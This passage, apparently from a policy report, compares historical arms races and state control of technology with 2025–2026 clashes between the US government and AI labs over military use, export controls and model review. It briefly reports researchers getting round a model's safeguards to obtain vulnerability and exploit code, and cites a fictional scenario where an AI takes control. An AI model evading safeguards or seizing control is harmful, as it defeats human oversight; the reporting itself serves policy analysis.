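| Cryptography, 1976–2000 | The NSA, then universities and companies too | The government, then companies | Growing fast | Tried to restrict it and mostly gave up |
| AI, 2026 | Private labs | Investors and customers | Very large | Not yet settled |

Private labs have most of the expertise in AI, private money funds its development, and customers all over the world already use it. By these measures, the atomic bomb is the precedent least like AI, and cryptography in the 1990s is a closer match. The comparison with cryptography would suggest that officials will struggle to control AI at all.

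But cryptography was unusually hard to control, because anyone with an ordinary computer could run strong encryption. The most capable AI models need enormous datacenters, and a lab can keep a model's weights on its own servers. Officials can find those datacenters and pressure the few companies that run them. They lose that advantage with any model whose weights a lab has published.

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that a government will not tolerate a private company with military power greater than its own. None of the American cases tests this. The nearest precedent is probably the British East India Company, which governed much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament first regulated the company in 1773 and set up a board to supervise it in 1784, but left it in private hands. The Crown took over its territories and army only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.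 Both Aschenbrenner and supporters of the soft nationalization thesis can cite the case, since the takeover came in a crisis after 85 years of regulation. The case also suggests that a government may tolerate a private army for a long time if it is far away and used against other people.

These cases suggest that the better default forecast is for the government to steer AI companies rather than take them over. The government became a long-term owner when it had paid for a technology that nobody else wanted to buy, and it seized existing companies mostly to keep wartime production going. But half a dozen cases cannot rule out a takeover after a shock that none of those governments faced.

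### Races that were not there

Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. Leo Szilard, who helped draft Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, had spent years trying to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. He pushed for an American bomb because he thought Hitler might get one first.

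By June 1942, however, the German leadership had decided against a full bomb program. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Roosevelt approved the American production plants six months later. The most expensive part of the race therefore began after Germany had dropped out, although nobody in Washington knew. Allied intelligence dispelled the fear of a German bomb only in 1944, and Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to building one at the end of the war than at the beginning.

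The Manhattan Project continued even after it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos then, but hardly any of his colleagues did. Gwern, in Obsolete, says the project's leaders should have asked at that point what they would do after winning.

Washington made two similar mistakes about Soviet weapons in the 1950s, and it made the opposite mistake at least twice.

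| Rival program | What Washington expected | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might be ahead | Germany decided against a full program in 1942 |
| Soviet M-4 and other long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 M-4s in 1956, and only 93 ever built |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1960–61 | Several hundred | Four |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 |
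| Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 ban | Compliance with the ban | The largest such program in history |

In response to the supposed bomber gap, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. Fears of a missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, the secret Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. The danger seemed to be a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

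Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND as an analyst at this time and worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and another young colleague did not join the generous pension plan, because they doubted they would live to collect. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The official estimate of September 1961, which drew on satellite photographs, gave the Soviets only 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg later put the true number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

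The small number of Soviet missiles also changed Ellsberg's mind about what the Soviets wanted. He had assumed that they were bent on conquest, as Hitler had been, but around 1960 they had passed up their one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. He took this as strong evidence that his assumption was wrong. The American buildup still continued after the missile gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

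In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) use this nuclear history to warn officials against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a buildup that does not suit the dangers a state actually faces. They blame cognitive and cultural biases, though self-interest probably also contributed. The air force, which would get most of the new missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the army and navy did, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 campaign. Obsolete points out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, borrowed the phrase in late 2024 when he warned of a "compute gap".

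### Races that were real

American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved their country years of work, which supports Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. But the case also supports his critics, because the American project turned the Soviet Union into a nuclear rival. Stalin's wartime program was small, and he ordered an all-out effort only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima.

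The hydrogen bomb is harder for the critics to explain. In 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash program, partly in the hope that restraint would set an example. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued their own program.

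Restraint also failed with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials cheated partly because they wrongly assumed the Americans were cheating too.

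The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected either side's mistake, which is a good argument for verification and against restraint without it. Yet the United States did not lose the Cold War, or any war, because it had given up biological weapons. A state that holds back alone can lose little if the weapon is not decisive, but it could lose much more by holding back on superintelligence if superintelligence is decisive.

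In the table, Washington raised the alarm about three programs and exaggerated all three. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the three were a random sample of American alarms, the true share of exaggerated ones could be as low as about 30%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample isn't random either, because people remember these alarms for being exaggerated. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been consistently too low for much of the 1960s, but that error never got a popular name.

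So the history doesn't show how likely China is to be racing. But it gives Washington a reason to spend a great deal on finding out, because mistakes in both directions did serious harm and better information corrected some of them. AI is harder to check than missiles, because a photograph of a datacenter, unlike one of a launch site, doesn't reveal whether it is being used to train a superintelligence or run a shopping app. The answer could also change quickly. Levin and Maas warn that a state may hold back from AGI only until it sees a clear way to build it, and may then start to sprint.

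### Whether arriving first is enough

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power less by inventing important technologies than by adopting them widely. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. Adoption is slow because factories need new layouts, workers need new skills, and engineers have to adapt the technology to thousands of tasks. American factories didn't get most of their power from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations opened. The country that gains most is therefore the one with a broad base of ordinary engineers, not necessarily the one with the best inventors.

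Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the greatest economic power because it spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely. A century later Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarizes Ding's explanation, which is that the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists and used computers across its economy. Japan's population, about half that of the United States, and its financial crash in the early 1990s could also explain the outcome.

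People who accept the theory still disagree about which country is ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI, while Graylin thinks China is already spreading it faster.

Ding's evidence is about economic power over decades, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about a lead of months that decides a war. The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, is a better test of Aschenbrenner's worry. It gave the United States much less than dominance, partly because the country had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and partly because its leaders were unwilling to use them to start a war. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

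A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into usable power. Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, but approving a model for classified military use can take more than 12 months. China could therefore catch up with a new American model before the US military had installed it.

The best reply to Ding is that a superintelligence could speed up its own adoption. In his account, adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills and redesign their work. A superintelligence could do the redesigning and supply the missing engineers, as it does for the robot factories in *AI 2027*. No earlier technology could do this, so Ding's historical cases cannot refute the reply. But factories still need land, power and raw materials, and officials still have to let the AI build them. In *AI 2027* officials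 do let it, and the American lead is still too short for the US to defeat China.

If Ding is right, the race to invent superintelligence matters less than governments think, but an AI takeover would still be almost as likely. To gain power from AI, a state would have to deploy it in its factories, ministries and armed forces as fast as it could. Agent-5 gains control after officials have deployed it this widely.

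## How closely AI labs have been tied to the US military since 2025

The Pentagon started hiring the leading AI labs directly in the summer of 2025, more than a year before it does so in *AI 2027*. By early 2026 it was publicly fighting one of them, Anthropic, over who decides how the military may use an AI model. As of late 2026, Anthropic had not given in, despite enormous pressure from the government.

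### Rules, contracts and uniforms

Several labs had once avoided military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies in November 2024. In February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. By the time the Pentagon came to buy, these companies no longer had a general rule against selling to it, though the policy changes themselves involved no sales and gave officials no power over the labs.

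Despite its reputation for caution, Anthropic was among the first AI labs to sell to the US military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on part of the later dispute, sets out the undisputed history. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for these users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. A monitor in Claude Gov scores each request for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interrupt the model. Of the arrangements made by 2025, Claude Gov is the clearest case of military demand shaping a model, although Anthropic still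 did the training.

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" by July 2026, but committed only about $2 million at the start. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two-year agreement paid it to help the department integrate AI into its work. The labs could receive much less than these maximum amounts. The Pentagon was buying products and engineers' time, so it could influence what the labs built for it, but nothing public about the agreements gave it a say over their other models, staff or pace of development.

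The Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve in June 2025. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir. They advise the Army part-time on adopting new technology. As officers, they must obey lawful orders, but the Army commands them only in their Army work, so it could not order Weil to change an OpenAI product. The executives could also influence the Army, since their companies want to sell to the military.

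In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The government was buying an ordinary product, and the purchase gave it no control over Google. But the plan to add Claude to the platform started the dispute with Anthropic.

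### What Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision.

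Over the next few months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said Claude could not yet do the work reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

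The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude on its own systems, Anthropic cannot read the requests, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon could have broken either promise without Anthropic finding out. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such terms at all. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception.

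Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts in January 2026. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

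Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude the same day.

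Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic could win in August and lose in September because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts.

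| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | A 2010 provision on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the government's actions for the time being | April 8: three appeals judges let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on most claims | September 25: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

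In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 provision, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but said it treated Claude differently because it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude.

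The judges in Washington gave the military much more leeway. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran, and Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with people making the final decisions.

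In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law concerns suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

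The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made the best argument for the Pentagon. It said that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for the military even without intending sabotage. This would be a serious worry if Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A supplier could still refuse to provide the next model, although any contractor can decline new business.

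AFPI says it was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. Those who filed for Anthropic included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the government's DPA powers, also filed for Anthropic, so he is not neutral in this dispute. After the September ruling, CCIA, a computer industry association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now had less idea what might get them designated.

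On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by that date. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still barred from Pentagon work under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protected its business with civilian agencies. MeriTalk had described a similar split in April, when defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other customers.

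The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Michael said on September 10 that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Anthropic wins in Washington, it will be able to compete for Pentagon contracts again, but the Pentagon won't have to give it any.

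### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. A few days later, after criticism from the public and employees, OpenAI added clearer language against spying on Americans.

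OpenAI's limits sound like the ones the Pentagon had just rejected, but OpenAI tied them largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though his judgment deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place. OpenAI may have kept more practical control than Anthropic had, because a lab that runs a model in the cloud on its own terms can add filters, whereas Anthropic had only a promise.

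xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems, according to news reports in February. Google followed in April, when The Information reported that its classified agreement discouraged the same two uses that Anthropic had refused but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. By September the military was using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and finding targets, where Michael said users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so.

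These agreements gave the Pentagon models for its most sensitive work and let officials decide how to use them within the law, but none gave it command of a lab.

### Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

While one part of the government was removing Claude, others were trying to get Anthropic's newest model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, so that they could fix their systems. It had briefed senior officials beforehand. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that Anthropic called productive.

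Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an agency under Hegseth was apparently adopting a model from a company he had labeled a national security risk. In May, government lawyers defended the label in court while officials were still working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

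Reports in early June suggested, according to the Cairo Review, that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for future cyberattacks. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published details, so it is unclear how much the agency uses the model or whether it has acted on anything the model found. If the reports are right, one of America's most capable models was being used to help prepare operations against China within two months of its announcement. Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed this, because they already permitted offensive cyber operations and neither of the company's two limits covers spying on foreign governments.

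Lin took the interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear Anthropic would sabotage its models. That interest also suggests that the government's need for the most capable model can outweigh its anger at the model's developer.

### Small contracts and large threats

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer. The company's award averaged at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) that it reported in February 2026.

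The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic are now small compared with the companies' revenue. In an October 2026 article scoring forecasts about AI, Benjamin Todd put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. Even if the Pentagon had spent the awards in full, it would have paid the two companies about $300 million a year, or 0.3% of that total. This excludes sales through contractors such as Palantir and the classified agreements of 2026, whose value is not public. But even if military revenue were ten times as large, it would be only 3% of the total. By comparison, Lockheed Martin, one of the companies Aschenbrenner uses as a model for The Project, gets about 70% of its sales from the US government.

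The threat to cancel Anthropic's Pentagon contract was weak compared with the threat to its business with other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to ask how the government's actions would affect them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," which is at least ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon award.

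The estimate comes from Anthropic, which was trying to win a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, Lin replied that her injunction had kept the worst measures from taking effect. Her ruling also limits how far officials can use this kind of pressure in the future. The Pentagon may stop buying from a lab, but she found that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid all military contractors from doing any business with that lab.

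### Taking command or still bargaining

The dispute can be read as a move by the state to take command of AI labs. Trump and Hegseth went far beyond ending a contract because a private company would not let the military decide how to use its product. The government then turned its position into a general rule. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of President Biden's restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The memorandum bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. In it, Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons (Constantin 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*) and directed the FBI and the Office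 of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading labs (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

The other reading is that the government acted as a powerful customer that still had to bargain, threaten and go to court. Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts for three months. Hegseth threatened to use the DPA but didn't. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon spent more than six months replacing Claude, and it has been in litigation since March. If the government had controlled the company, it would have kept the model and removed the limits on its use.

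The second reading better describes the government's relationship with Anthropic. In this dispute, the Pentagon wanted to decide how the military uses the models it buys. It never asked to choose Anthropic's researchers, delay a model or direct its training. The Pentagon has largely succeeded with its other suppliers, which is a real but narrow increase in state control.

Having several willing suppliers may also reduce the government's need for deeper control, because it has less reason to seize any of them and each is less able to refuse. The Cairo Review argues that the episode is a step in soft nationalization and that the state will take a harder line once a model becomes indispensable. The Pentagon did take a harder line, but it also made sure that no single model was indispensable. Michael said that relying on only one had been a mistake regardless of any dispute. The government's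 need for control could change if one lab pulled far ahead of the others, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The interest in Mythos gives some idea of how officials might then behave.

China had little to do with the quarrel. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in his announcement. Both said that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. This is good evidence that military dependence on AI can lead officials to tighten control without a race. Rivalry with China may still partly explain the hurry to put AI into the armed forces.

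The dispute could also make labs less willing to warn about their own models. Anthropic set one of its two limits because it judged that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular military job, and other labs will know that saying the same about their models could cost them billions of dollars. In a brief for the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment could discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing how it might go catastrophically wrong. Lin's ruling provides some protection, but the appeals court upheld a designation that followed from the same refusal. In *AI 2027*, the decision to keep using Agent-4 depends on whether people believe the researchers who say it isn't safe. Officials who have spent months treating a lab's doubts as disloyalty may be less likely to believe such warnings.

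### The record beside *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, and bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. The scenario correctly predicted that the Pentagon would contract directly with AI labs, but the actual contracts were public, came more than a year earlier, and went to four labs instead of one. The NSA's reported use of Mythos resembles the cyber operations in OpenBrain's contract.

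The forecast of slow integration was about half right. Anthropic's top secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic cannot simply update a model already in use. Ordinary office work has changed less than the contracts suggest. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to email or be used to build AI agents. Other users may have had better tools, since in July the platform's staff were training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

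Integration was faster in military operations. In 2024, the armed forces began using Claude in connection with these operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude in its classified systems, which is quick for a department that often takes years to buy software. Bureaucracy seems to delay AI much less when commanders or political leaders badly want it, which is also when a mistake would do the most damage.

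The biggest difference is that OpenBrain and the Pentagon get along in *AI 2027*, whereas the lab the military actually relied on most refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its place. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less exposed to a hidden flaw in any one model, and it could compare the models' answers. But Michael wanted several because the lead changes every month or so, and he wants troops to have whichever model is ahead. If the Pentagon achieves that, a new model could reach the armed forces soon after its release, before anyone has had much time to find out whether it is safe.

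## How far Washington controls the release, ownership and pace of AI models

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military may use a model it has bought. Most decisions about AI fall outside such contracts, and the US government has more power over some of them than others. In June 2026, the government took one lab's newest model off the market and got another lab to delay a launch. Officials have discussed owning part of a lab, but there is no public evidence that the government has bought a share. It has almost no control over how fast the labs develop AI.

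### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A lab can ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. The order is almost entirely about cybersecurity and contains nothing about models that might deceive or escape from their developers.

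Trump had revoked President Biden's reporting requirement on taking office, so the order was a cautious change of direction. Under a draft in May, the government would have asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The final order cut this to 30 days. Trump also specified that the section on model review does not authorize compulsory licenses or permits for new models.

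The administration finished the details of the review in early August and decided not to publish them. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes them, citing sources briefed on the White House's meetings with industry. The review covers only closed models, whose weights stay with the lab. During the 30 days, the lab has to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. To qualify, a model must be "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk", but nobody had clearly defined either term. A month later, one source told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a frontier model (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

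Officials encouraged the labs to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which suits a review meant to protect banks and hospitals from hackers. The review would do little to stop an AI takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, because Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain without being released. A lab that follows the real framework can use a new model for its own research for months before officials see it.

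### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organizations. Researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

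On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

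The Commerce Department issued the directive under its power over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind. Anthropic might have had a case in court, because the department had traditionally not treated online access to a model as an export. The company chose to comply and negotiate, which left the legal question open.

The restriction ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. On June 30 the department lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

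*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power for its research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

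Fable 5 was probably not dangerous enough to justify this. Anthropic tested less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the attack code, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted its product back, but outsiders could check its claim. Officials had to judge a three-day-old model quickly and may have preferred to risk being too strict.

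Whether or not the officials were right, the episode is evidence of how much control the government has. The clause against compulsory licensing applied to only one section of Trump's order, and the Commerce Department's export powers were as broad as before. The department withdrew a model with one letter, though by Anthropic's account hundreds of millions of people could use it. Anthropic objected more to the process than to the power. It has said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

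### Requests that are hard to refuse

Other labs could see what had happened to Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch at the government's request. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. Officials even approved individual customers, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

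In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the American approach a system of soft compliance. She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. This fairly describes the situation in June, when a lab could either delay voluntarily or risk a compulsory delay. It may be less true of a lab that publishes its weights, because the framework excludes open models and export controls generally do not cover published technology.

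Five Democratic senators objected that the White House was giving the labs shifting, ad hoc instructions instead of clear rules. They also questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. A secret standard for which models are too risky to release lets officials be strict with a lab they dislike and lenient with one they favor, and the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklist.

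In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When it started work in mid-October, it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

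Washington's actual agreement with the labs is nonbinding. On December 3, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The leaders also set January dates for control standards and for reviews by the companies' boards, as Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

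The task force is a little like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, since officials and executives plan for the labs together. But the fictional committee can vote to stop using a model, a power the real task force lacks under its nonbinding agreement. The companies will choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to anger a client. The auditors could still be useful if they report problems to the government as well as to the company that hired them.

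### Shares in the labs

In June 2026 Trump planned to meet AI companies to discuss giving the American public a share in them. He had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for this plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Reports emerged in early July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). That stake would be worth about $42 billion at OpenAI's June valuation of about $850 billion.

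Three months later, the idea had made little progress. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). No deal with either company had become public by early December.

The Intel deal shows that such a stake might bring little control. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, paid for mostly with grants it had already promised. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two weeks earlier, when the government held no stake, Trump had put far more pressure on Intel by publicly demanding that its chief executive resign.

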